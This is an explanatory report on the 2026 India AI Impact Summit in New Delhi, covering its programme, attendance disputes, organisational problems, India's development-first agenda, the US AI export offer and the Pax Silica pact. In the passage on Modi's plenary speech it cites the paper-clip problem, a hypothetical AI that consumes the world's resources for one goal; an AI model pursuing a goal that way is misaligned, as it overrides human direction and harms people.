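# The 2026 India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi

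## The summit and the series it belongs to

The India AI Impact Summit was an intergovernmental meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) that India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and the first held in the Global South (the developing and emerging economies, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America). More than 20 heads of state or government attended, along with the chief executives of several leading AI companies, and the meeting produced a declaration that the United States, China and Russia all endorsed. A public exhibition ran alongside the diplomacy and drew far more people. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by researchers from the American think tank Brookings who attended, called the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". That is accurate by attendance but understates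 the diplomacy, since India won endorsements from the United States and the United Kingdom that France had failed to get a year earlier.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, to get governments to agree that the most capable AI systems carried serious risks and to cooperate on studying and testing them. South Korea and Britain built on that with the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit in February 2025 and widened the agenda to include sustainability, human rights and access to the technology. The United States and Britain declined to join its final statement. India named its meeting the AI Impact Summit. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India,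 reports 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's.

The series has no fixed agenda, which accounts for part of this drift. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) points out that the host has typically decided who takes part, and that each summit's focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. But governments that were not hosting had also begun to change their vocabulary before the New Delhi summit. Singh and colleagues recount that in 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

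*Frontier AI*, one of two terms from the Bletchley meeting still in use, means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines it as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, and also includes narrower systems with comparably harmful capabilities. Because newer models have surpassed them, models that were at the frontier in 2023 no longer qualify.

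*Catastrophic risk* is the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale, for example through biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. The governments that met at Bletchley warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their meeting also led to a regular scientific review of the evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition, came out shortly before the New Delhi summit, where its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, presented it. The research institute IISD summarises the report's three categories of risk as malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic effects, such as those on jobs and human autonomy. Catastrophic risks fall mostly under the first two categories.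 Much of the discussion in New Delhi was closer to the systemic effects.

The Indian organisers emphasised *diffusion*, the spread of AI use through an economy and across countries, over building new frontier models. One example that doesn't need a frontier laboratory to run it is India's Kisan e-Mitra, a voice chatbot that lets farmers ask about a state income-support scheme in 11 regional languages. *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, puts its traffic at more than 20,000 queries a day.

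They do need *compute*, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips called GPUs. Training frontier models uses the most. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to a digest of the safety report on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. Running a finished model takes far less compute per query, but the total grows with every new user, so a country that cares only about diffusion still has to find chips or rent time on somebody else's.

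### Programme

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) organised the summit under the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that funds compute, datasets, models and skills. It was held at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. An early background note from IndiaAI gives the dates as 19 and 20 February, but by early February the official dates were the 16th to the 20th. Two days into the event, the government extended the exhibition to the 21st, as the state broadcaster's News On AIR reported in *Govt extends India AI Impact Expo to Feb 21 following overwhelming response* (2026). Some accounts therefore end the summit on the 20th and others on the 21st, the day the declaration appeared.

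Prime Minister Narendra Modi was due to open the India AI Impact Expo, the summit's exhibition, at 5 p.m. on Monday 16 February. His office had announced over 300 pavilions, more than 600 start-ups and 13 country pavilions in PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Expo 2026 on 16th February*. Panels and keynotes filled Monday and Tuesday. According to IndiaAI's *Agenda*, the organisers were also due to publish casebooks on Tuesday about the use of AI in health, energy, education, agriculture, gender empowerment and disability. Wednesday was for a research symposium and industry sessions.

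Thursday the 19th was the day for heads of government. PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February* lists an opening ceremony at 9:40, with speeches by Modi, the French president Emmanuel Macron and the UN secretary-general, followed by the leaders' tour of the pavilions. At the leaders' plenary, which began at noon, heads of state, ministers and senior figures from international organisations set out what they wanted on governance, infrastructure and cooperation. At 5:30 Modi attended a roundtable where chief executives and the Indian government discussed investment, research, supply chains and the deployment of AI systems. Friday's agenda included a council meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that works on AI policy, and the adoption of the declaration.

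Neither the American nor the Chinese head of state attended. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, led the American delegation. The dates clashed with the Lunar New Year, China's biggest holiday. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google attended. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, cancelled a few days before the summit, and Bill Gates withdrew hours before his keynote. Jett and Perlo (2026), in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, reported that several attendees had noticed a trade-off: the summit was open to far more people than earlier ones, but fewer of the senior politicians and executives who make policy attended.

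The next two hosts were also settled in New Delhi. Swiss president Guy Parmelin announced at a session with Modi and other leaders that Geneva would hold the 2027 summit, and Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates would follow in 2028. The Emirates will also co-chair the Geneva meeting, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit*. The Swiss have since set the dates, 21 and 22 June 2027, and a theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) divides the theme into two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use.

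### Sutras and chakras

The summit had three broad themes, which India called *sutras*, a Sanskrit word that IndiaAI defines as guiding principles or essential threads. "People" stood for AI that respects rights and cultures, works in many languages and leaves nobody out. "Planet" covered both the resources that AI consumes and its possible uses against climate change. "Progress" covered the fair distribution of AI's economic benefits, including access to data, compute and models.

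A *chakra* is a centre of focused energy and action. The summit had seven, each a more specific theme with its own intergovernmental working group, and the Press Information Bureau stated that over 100 countries had engaged with them. In plain terms they were:

- **Human Capital:** teaching people to work with AI and helping workers whose jobs change.
- **Inclusion for Social Empowerment:** AI that serves different languages, cultures and abilities.
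- **Safe and Trusted AI:** transparency, accountability and shared tools for checking AI systems.
- **Science:** using AI in research, and widening the circle of countries that do such research.
- **Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency:** AI that needs less energy and fewer resources.
- **Democratizing AI Resources:** wider access to compute, data and models.
- **AI for Economic Growth and Social Good:** finding applications that work, for instance in farming or health care, and spreading them.

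Safety, the whole subject of the Bletchley Park summit, was one of seven chakras in New Delhi. The background note also lists it last among the three aims of the People sutra, after human development and inclusivity.

Officials did not always use the labels consistently. The Prime Minister's Office called People, Planet and Progress "chakras" in its announcement of the expo, and the working groups' titles are longer in some documents than in others. India's 2025 national AI governance guidelines also use the word "sutras", but for seven principles unrelated to the summit's three.

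### How many people came

Brookings gives 300,000 and Carnegie India about 600,000. Both figures can be traced to official statements, made at different times about different things.

On the opening Monday, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, told reporters that more than 250,000 people had registered. He said the ministry had set no limit because it never expected so many, Lokmat Times reported. The next day Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge, put attendance so far at more than 70,000, according to Voice&Data. Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21; Here's Why* reports that at about the time the summit was extended, he cited over 300,000 registrations and nearly 250,000 visitors to the exhibition. By then the website had stopped taking registrations and displayed a notice that the site was at capacity. At the closing press conference on Friday,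 Vaishnaw said there had been more than 500,000 visitors, according to News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026). In March Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, told Parliament that about 600,000 people had visited the expo and that the online streams had drawn over 900,000 cumulative views, according to the agency report in Rediff's *Galgotias University Removed from AI Expo*.

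The Brookings number matches the registrations at midweek, and the Carnegie India number matches the government's final tally of visitors. If registrations stopped at a little over 300,000, it is hard to see how 600,000 different people could have attended. The daily pace is also odd. Some 530,000 visitors would have had to arrive after Vaishnaw's Tuesday count, with the hall closed to the public on Thursday. That is roughly 130,000 on each remaining public day, compared with 70,000 at the start. Repeat visits would explain much of this, since someone who came on three days may have been counted three times, so the larger figure is safest read as a number of visits. On either figure, the crowd was enormous for a series that began as a closed meeting.

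### What went wrong

The organisers were not ready for that crowd. Nolan (2026) described the first day in *Inside India's AI Impact Summit*, written for *Fortune*. Around midday, staff cleared exhibitors from the hall without warning to prepare for Modi's visit. The gates stayed shut until about 6 p.m., while attendees argued with police outside. Dhananjay Yadav, whose company NeoSapien makes wearable AI devices, had heard that the area was secure and left his display models behind. They disappeared, and the Delhi police later recovered them using camera footage. One woman spent three hours in traffic and then two more in the entry queue. Vaishnaw apologised on the Tuesday.

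Traffic was bad all week because the police close whole roads for important guests, and dozens were in the city. Some delegates walked miles to get away from the venue. Bengio, who was due at the Canadian embassy to discuss the safety report, was stuck at a roadblock for 45 minutes and spoke over a blurry video link instead.

Business Today (2026) reported that on Thursday the 19th, the day of the plenary, the organisers admitted only invited dignitaries, official delegates and accredited journalists. People who had registered for that day could not get in. Krishnan had mentioned on Monday that the 19th would be an exception, but he announced the closure in full only on Wednesday, when many visitors from outside Delhi had presumably already travelled.

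The incident most people remember involved a robot dog. On Tuesday Neha Singh, a communications professor at Galgotias, a private Indian university, introduced a four-legged robot called Orion to the state television channel DD News as the work of the university's Centre of Excellence. Viewers soon recognised it as the Go2, a standard product of the Chinese company Unitree that sells from $1,600. Roy (2026) reports in *India's AI embarrassment when robot dog made in China put on display* that the university first complained of a "propaganda campaign", then apologised on Wednesday after the authorities had ordered it to take down its stand. It called Singh "ill-informed", while she maintained that she had never explicitly claimed the robot as the university's creation. The opposition Congress party took advantage of the incident by pointing out that the IT minister had shared the false report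 online and then deleted it, as Jett and Perlo noted.

Two Indian officials conceded to Roy that the episode had embarrassed the country. The embarrassment is understandable, since the expo existed to show what India could build for itself. But the episode is very weak evidence about Indian technology, because it involved only one of the more than 900 exhibitors Prasada counted for Parliament.

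## India's case for putting development and access first

Two months before the summit, S. Krishnan explained the name "Impact Summit" in a conversation with CSIS, a Washington think tank. He said India had tried to "move away from the emphasis on safety" and to concentrate on what AI could do for human development. The transcript, *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), is the fullest account of this reasoning from any of the summit's organisers.

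Indian officials made their case in pieces, across speeches, interviews and a background note. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Most people will meet AI as users, and very few will ever build it.
2. A handful of countries and companies hold the resources for building it.
3. Exclusion from AI is itself a harm.
4. An international forum should therefore start by widening access and spreading uses that already work.

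### Users, builders and the cost of exclusion

Ashwini Vaishnaw expects the return on AI investment to come from applications in fields such as health care and farming, and he believes that smaller, specialised models can handle more than 90% of uses, according to the edited remarks in *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology* (2026). He gave no source for the 90%. The figure also doesn't measure the value of those uses, and the remaining ones could include the most lucrative and the most dangerous. But there is a respectable economic argument for his focus on applications. Sharma (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, written for the Indian think tank Takshashila, points out that the long-term gains from a general-purpose technology come from its widespread adoption.

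Krishnan gave doctors and teachers as examples. A country with too few doctors can help the ones it has get better results by giving them diagnostic tools. He called this a chance to "leapfrog", a word development economists often use for countries that skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones.

Abhishek Singh, the head of the IndiaAI Mission, estimated in Voice&Data's *India AI Impact Summit powering inclusion at global scale* that 500 million Indians make no meaningful use of online services. Many of them can't read a web address in English, type comfortably or get past a captcha. A service that understands speech in their own language would remove these obstacles.

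Kavita Bhatia, the mission's chief operating officer, and Anurag Deb, an adviser there, wrote in an op-ed that high-income countries host 86% of the world's top high-performance computing systems, while low-income countries have less than 0.1% of data-centre capacity. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes 'democratic diffusion' of technology* (2026) reported that they want developing countries to move from being "AI takers" to "AI makers". In IndiaAI's background note, the organisers also complained that systems built by a few dominant actors mostly reflect the languages and customs of the places where those actors work.

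If most people only need to use AI, it is less clear why their countries should pay to build it. Debjani Ghosh, who worked on the summit's group for economic growth and social good, told a Carnegie Endowment podcast that choosing between frontier research and diffusion is the wrong debate, because a country that can't turn its own data into models will be spreading imported AI, with no guarantee that the supply will stay open. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from MP-IDSA, a think tank that India's defence ministry funds, raises a more suspicious version of this worry. It warns that rich countries could use "responsible AI" as a cover for denying technology to poorer ones, by setting vague thresholds for what counts as unsafe.

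The background note also describes the harm of exclusion. Workers lose their jobs in countries that cannot retrain them, and communities whose languages the models lack fall further behind. The organisers argued that poorer governments lack the tools to audit AI systems or test them before release, so effective oversight could be limited to advanced regions. This argument makes access a condition of safety rather than a competing goal.

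All this shows that access matters, but to put it *first*, India also needs a reason why frontier risk can wait or is somebody else's job. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) argued in October that India is not yet pushing the frontier, so wider adoption and its consequences are the more immediate concern. That is true of India's laboratories, but a country without a frontier model can still be harmed by somebody else's. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, gave a better reason at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. According to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), he argued that developing countries must close their capacity gaps before they can take a meaningful part in governing AI. Even this is a stronger argument for building capacity early than for leaving catastrophic risk until later.

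### Modi's two speeches

Modi spoke twice on Thursday 19 February. At the opening ceremony he called for AI to be "democratized", especially in the Global South, and said it must not reduce human beings to data points or raw material. He compared AI to satellite navigation, which suggests a route but leaves the driver to choose. PMIndia's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) gives the full English text.

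The speech also introduced the acronym MANAV, the Hindi word for human, which stands for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and valid and legitimate systems. Modi explained national sovereignty to mean that data belongs to those who generate it, which is odd because the people and companies that generate data are not nations. Vaishnaw told reporters the next day that practically every minister he had met responded warmly to the vision, though ministers seem unlikely to object to any of these principles.

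Modi said that some countries and companies treat AI as a strategic asset to develop confidentially, whereas India wants to share it as a global common good. He argued that open code would also be safer because millions of young people could work on improving it. The safety claim is contested. According to MP-IDSA, supporters of tighter controls argued around the time of the Bletchley summit that advanced AI is too risky to release without restrictions, and open-source developers replied that leaving it to closed, for-profit companies could be just as harmful.

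Modi drew the sharpest contrast with Bletchley when he said that some people see fear in AI and others see fortune, and put India in the second group. Survey data support him. Krishnan's interviewer at CSIS cited a 2025 Pew poll in which 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 19% of Indians. Krishnan explained the gap by saying that earlier machines replaced manual labour, while AI threatens white-collar work, which makes up a smaller share of jobs in India than in rich countries. That may be right for the country as a whole, but India's technology workforce is a large exception, and Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (*TIME*), heard little mention at the summit that AI coding tools might displace it.

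At the leaders' plenary, a few hours after declaring that India sees no fear in AI, Modi was more cautious. He wanted the Global South's priorities at the centre of AI governance and made three suggestions: a trusted global framework for training data, a "glass box" approach in which companies keep their safety rules visible and verifiable, and AI guided by human values. To illustrate the third, he cited the paper-clip problem, one of the best-known illustrations of losing control of AI, in which a machine with a single goal uses up the world's resources to achieve it. He drew the mild lesson that humans must always determine the direction. PMIndia's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) is an official summary, not a transcript, so his exact words are unclear.

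Modi's more concrete requests concerned harms that ordinary users already face. He wanted labels on AI-generated content, like the nutrition labels on food, and AI services that are safe for children. He addressed risk while putting development first, but that priority affected which risks he made practical proposals for.

### Digital public infrastructure as a model

Much of India's confidence comes from its *digital public infrastructure*, which consists of shared, state-backed systems for functions such as proving identity and making payments. Government agencies and private companies build their own services on these systems. Krishnan described how the systems work together. Aadhaar, a biometric identity system, covers about 98% of the population. Being able to prove their identity makes it easier for people to get a phone connection and a bank account, and a scheme called Jan Dhan brought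 practically every household into the banking system. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money between accounts by phone, so a customer can pay a street vendor without cash.

About 600 million people use DigiLocker, which stores authenticated documents. Indian students applying abroad used to have to collect seals from several government offices and an embassy. Now the foreign university can check their degree with a click.

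Officials want to repeat this design for AI. Abhishek Singh told Voice&Data that compute, datasets and foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks) would form a common layer, as identity and payments do now. Someone building a health-care application would use that layer through an "orchestration layer", which he compared to UPI, instead of having to find chips, data and a model separately. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Saurabh Garg, the civil servant who chaired the group on AI resources, traces the summit's Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI directly to Aadhaar and UPI.

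They also want to run AI on top of the systems India already has. Krishnan gave the example of lending. A vegetable seller usually has no credit history, and a bank can't afford to investigate the seller for a small loan. But UPI records what the seller has received and paid out. An AI system could use those records to estimate cash flow and risk, which would make small loans cheaper to issue. Krishnan acknowledged that there were not yet many other obvious uses.

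The lending example is convincing because the data already exist and the main obstacle is administrative cost. The comparison between compute and payments is weaker. Once a payment system is running, one more transaction costs almost nothing, and another country can copy the design. But a GPU running one start-up's model can't run another's at the same time, and a government that adopts the Indian scheme still has to find its own chips. India can export the method cheaply, and it has begun to do so. Krishnan said India had agreements on digital public infrastructure with many countries of the Global South and hoped to add AI to them. In October India presented its model of shared compute and open datasets as one of ten pilot countries in a programme with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, as IANS reported in *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge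 AI gap* (2026).

### Support from outside the government

Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India credits India with a "third way" in AI governance, negotiating between the major AI powers and advancing the priorities of developing countries. In the collection by Singh and colleagues, she argues that the summit established last-mile diffusion as a legitimate organising principle for international cooperation, rather than something to take up once the safety questions are settled. She adds that rules for AI can entrench the existing concentration of capability, so countries outside the frontier have an interest in who writes them, a point the officials mostly left implicit.

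Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing start-up Humane Intelligence, liked the slogan, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". She told Perrigo that no credible Western AI summit would have used it, and she thought it made happiness and flourishing respectable subjects for such a meeting.

In *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026), the research group Research ICT Africa welcomed the summit for treating AI as a path to development and challenging the narrow agendas of earlier summits. Its researchers also want their own safety agenda, focused on harms already common in their region, such as AI-enabled hate campaigns and election interference. But they called the declaration's governance commitments "operationally thin" and regretted that no new coalition of middle powers had come out of New Delhi. Their criticism carries particular weight because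 they share India's priorities and wanted the summit to do more about them.

Part of the thinness comes from the central idea, diffusion, which has no agreed measure. *India the Olympics of AI*, from Harvard's Ash Center, asks whether it means the number of people with access to AI tools, the number of local entrepreneurs building on them, or the share of the economy that uses them. Ghosh's working group found that the world has no common standard for "impact" either. Abhishek Singh did name a test for India, whether a large proportion of those 500 million people start using online services, but no comparable target exists for the Global South.

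### National promotion and the open doors

The most immediate objection was that the summit served to advertise India, as Perrigo thought the Paris summit had done for France. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, told Computer Weekly in *India AI Impact Summit begins* that the event's size served a communications goal, to "produce narratives at volume". He expected the interests of power and profit to come first that week, when Delhi hotel rooms were reaching $6,000 a night.

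The organisers were fairly open about wanting to promote India's own AI industry. Abhishek Singh listed three objectives for the summit. The first was to position India as a "country of strength" in building AI solutions and the place to go for AI talent and outsourcing, and the second concerned the Global South. Modi ended his opening speech by inviting his audience to design and develop in India and deliver to the world.

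The charge that India is promoting its industry is accurate, but the government can still be right that access to AI is too narrow. The more serious problem is that a host promoting its industry would rather not discuss some subjects. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer and civil liberties activist, told Perrigo that she was still waiting for discussions of job losses, power infrastructure and the effect on artists.

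At his closing press conference, Vaishnaw pointed to the 250,000 students the summit had involved, for which it had received a Guinness World Record, and called it a summit for the youth, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He was partly answering the opposition Congress party, which he accused of trying to disrupt the event. When a reporter asked how long AI would take to reach the last person in India, he gave no date but promised hard work, citing his party's principle of *antyodaya*, or serving the last person in society.

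Independent observers agreed with some of this. Sharma found the summit chaotic but "more democratised in terms of access". CNTI's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes students who came more as participants than as spectators and were trying to work out where the technology was going and how to position themselves. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, applauded the summit, the first in the series that was not invitation-only.

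Nelson also criticised the organisers for keeping civil society groups out of the main discussions on Thursday, when the chief executives spoke. The panel on which she raised this was in a far-off room, in the last session of the last day. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, recount her criticism and add that it was the summit's only all-women panel. According to Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Impact Summit promises little more than spectacle*, an analysis of the 793 public events found that government bodies and large technology companies had most of the power over the agenda. OpenUK, a British open-technology organisation, says in its *AI Impact Summit 2026 AI Openness Report* (2026) that the group taking part in the key conversations was narrower than at past summits, even Bletchley Park, which had about 100 attendees.

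Letting the public into the exhibition was a real improvement, particularly for students who could never have gone to Bletchley, but it gave them no say over what governments agreed. The working groups were better evidence than the attendance figures that India had given others a say, though Vaishnaw made little of them. Krishnan told CSIS that about 14 countries were co-chairing the groups with India, and MP-IDSA lists Rwanda, Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt, Indonesia and the Philippines among them.

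## What the United States and other delegations wanted

The American delegation accepted one of India's premises, that developing countries were falling behind in the use of AI, and offered to sell them American AI technology. Michael Kratsios brought Jacob Helberg, who handles economic affairs at the State Department, and William Kimmitt, who runs international trade at the Commerce Department, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The team was well suited to making export deals. Many other delegations wanted the technology but were nervous about relying on Washington for it.

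### The American speech

Kratsios told the summit on 20 February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) notes that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had spoken the same morning.

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), published by the White House, Kratsios argued that AI governance must be local because it has to fit the needs of particular people. He said that international bodies slow adoption through bureaucracy and central control, and that powers governments take in the name of safety could end up serving tyrants. He also claimed that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. As a warning, he cited nuclear power, which he thinks the world abandoned out of fear.

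Part of this would have appealed to Indian listeners, some of whom already suspected rich countries of using safety as a pretext for withholding technology. Kratsios was less tactful in dismissing climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions", since the summit's themes included "Planet" and inclusion. He welcomed the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but doubted that much else had changed. As evidence he cited the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which he accused of maintaining an atmosphere of fear.

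He supported some regulation, including an American national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property, and rules specific to each sector and use. Brookings noted that he described regulatory frameworks as a necessity in the same speech. But he objected to rules written above the national level. Leaving rules to each country works reasonably well for a hospital's diagnostic software, which a national health regulator can inspect, but badly for a cyberattack launched from abroad with a model built in a third country. The speech contains no proposal for such cases. The United States had also withdrawn its support from the International AI Safety Report, though it could still endorse a declaration whose commitments were all voluntary.

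*AI sovereignty* is a country's ability to decide how it builds, runs and uses AI without depending on the goodwill of others. Kratsios defined "real" sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He said American firms would gladly supply the best components ("They build it; it's yours"). Governments should adopt these now, he said, while their own companies work on alternatives, instead of waiting until they have tried and failed to build everything themselves.

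### What Washington had to sell

The main instrument, the American AI Exports Program, predated the summit. President Trump ordered its creation in July 2025 and the Commerce Department launched it that October, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, a law firm's summary. The programme promotes the whole *stack*, meaning all the layers of technology an AI service needs, as one export.

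Applications opened six weeks after the New Delhi summit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) invited American companies to form consortia and propose packages with five layers:

- hardware for running AI
- systems for moving and labelling data
- models
- security for those models
- applications for particular sectors or tasks

The Commerce Department then consults other departments, including State, War and Energy, before it designates a package. Designation can bring lobbying by American officials, easier access to federal finance and priority attention for export controls. That last benefit matters because advanced American chips often need an export licence, and a package is of little use without chips.

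Companies submitted 78 applications to the export program by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, by which time it had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, after "super intelligence". American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu", according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Only 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, anchor the 33 consortia, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026).

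One package, from the business-software company Salesforce, combines the company's own cloud architecture, data-governance software and platform for AI agents, which run on Salesforce's models or other developers'. A government that buys it will in effect be renting a service, which is not quite the same as "it's yours". It also looks a lot like the vendor lock-in that Kratsios promised to avoid. A second phase, due to open on 30 November, may help, since Stan reports that companies can use it to seek support for a single deal without offering the full stack. That would make it easier for a buyer to combine American chips with somebody else's model.

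In June, *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urged the administration to treat the scheme as economic statecraft, not as a way of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. The November list doesn't dispel this concern, because it includes Microsoft and IBM, which foreign governments already know well.

In New Delhi Kratsios announced several additions to the programme, including the National Champions Initiative, which is for countries that fear imports will crowd out their own AI companies. The Commerce Department will include a partner country's leading firms in a customised version of the American package, so an Indian developer could in principle supply the language model while American companies supply the chips and the cloud. This is probably the most attractive part of the offer for India, but Americans would assemble the package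 and could remove the Indian firm whenever they chose.

Two more initiatives address what Kratsios saw as the special problems of developing countries, a lack of money and a lack of technical skill. For skills there is the US Tech Corps, a new branch of the Peace Corps, the American government's overseas volunteer service. It will place technically trained volunteers with countries that import American AI, to help them get applications working in public services such as health and education. (The White House called it the Tech Prosperity Corps; MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports Standards Financing to New Global Strategies* and Brookings use the shorter name.)

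The financing is less clear. Kratsios listed new AI programmes at the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation, the Trade and Development Agency and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, plus a new fund at the World Bank. The White House announcement keeps the first two and the World Bank fund but replaces the others with the State Department and the Small Business Administration. Neither version gives amounts, which, along with interest rates, are most of what a country that can't afford a data centre needs to know.

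The last initiative concerned technical standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. America's standards institute, NIST, will help industry develop the standards. Kratsios said that the United States preferred to work with local technologies "rather than imposing global standards". Six weeks later, Kimmitt hoped that the world's next AI infrastructure would rest on "American technology, standards, and values", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. The two statements are compatible if other countries choose to adopt American standards, but countries that have already bought the full stack will have little choice.

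### Pax Silica

The United States also has a pact on AI supply chains, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025. Its members cooperate on areas including critical minerals, semiconductors, manufacturing and energy. In the founding declaration, they committed to promoting "trusted technology" and economic security. India was not in the initial group, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, but it joined on 20 February, the day of Kratsios's speech.

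The pact became more detailed nine months later, on 15 November, when Helberg gathered the members in San Francisco and ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, India, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes two kinds of assets they agreed to protect. One is sensitive technology, including materials, software and know-how, that could give a hostile country a military advantage or economic leverage if it stole or acquired them. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems.

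The signatories proposed five working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption across the economy, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security. They also called for each country to strengthen enforcement of its rules against "undue access, influence or control". But the agreement imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

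In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of that Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The department also proposed up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo with AI, starting in Panama, but the newspaper had not confirmed a recipient by mid-November.

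The declaration doesn't name China, but its passages on economic coercion and "non-market" practices are almost certainly aimed at it. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, read them that way, calling the group an "exclusive small circle" and predicting that excluding China would raise costs and slow innovation. There was also opposition in the Philippines, which did not sign, where tens of thousands of people protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026).

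India's membership is awkward for its message at the summit. On the Thursday Modi said that India wanted to share AI as a global common good, and the next day his government joined a group meant to keep parts of the technology from outsiders. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, told Jett and Perlo that India was the country most confidently rejecting the idea of AI as a race between America and China. That fairly describes India's rhetoric, but on supply chains India has sided with the United States. Its reason is understandable, because it needs a reliable source of chips to provide compute for hundreds of millions of new users, and the United States controls access to the best ones.

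### China, Europe and the next host

Perrigo described China, the world's second AI power and India's strategic adversary, as "all but absent" from the summit. The Lunar New Year is enough to explain a small delegation, and China later endorsed the declaration, so the low attendance should not be read as a boycott. The declaration, a non-binding text about sharing AI's benefits, required nothing of Beijing and fitted its public position. The same Science and Technology Daily commentary argued that AI depends on open-source work and a division of labour across countries, and that a few governments cannot define its governance for everyone. China and the United States thus both supported India's text, although China wanted wider participation in making rules and the United States rejected global rules altogether. Chinese companies also have an interest in open markets, since export controls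 fall mainly on them.

The United Kingdom continued part of the project it began at Bletchley Park, and Brookings credits it with releasing the International AI Safety Report. It also stayed close to Washington, making the same choices on the Paris and New Delhi statements and signing in San Francisco. Kratsios nonetheless boasted that America's biggest AI and chip companies were each worth more than the entire FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed firms.

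France and the EU also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but neither they nor any other EU member signed the San Francisco one. In its press release about the summit, the EU highlighted the pledge to share AI's benefits with all of humanity.

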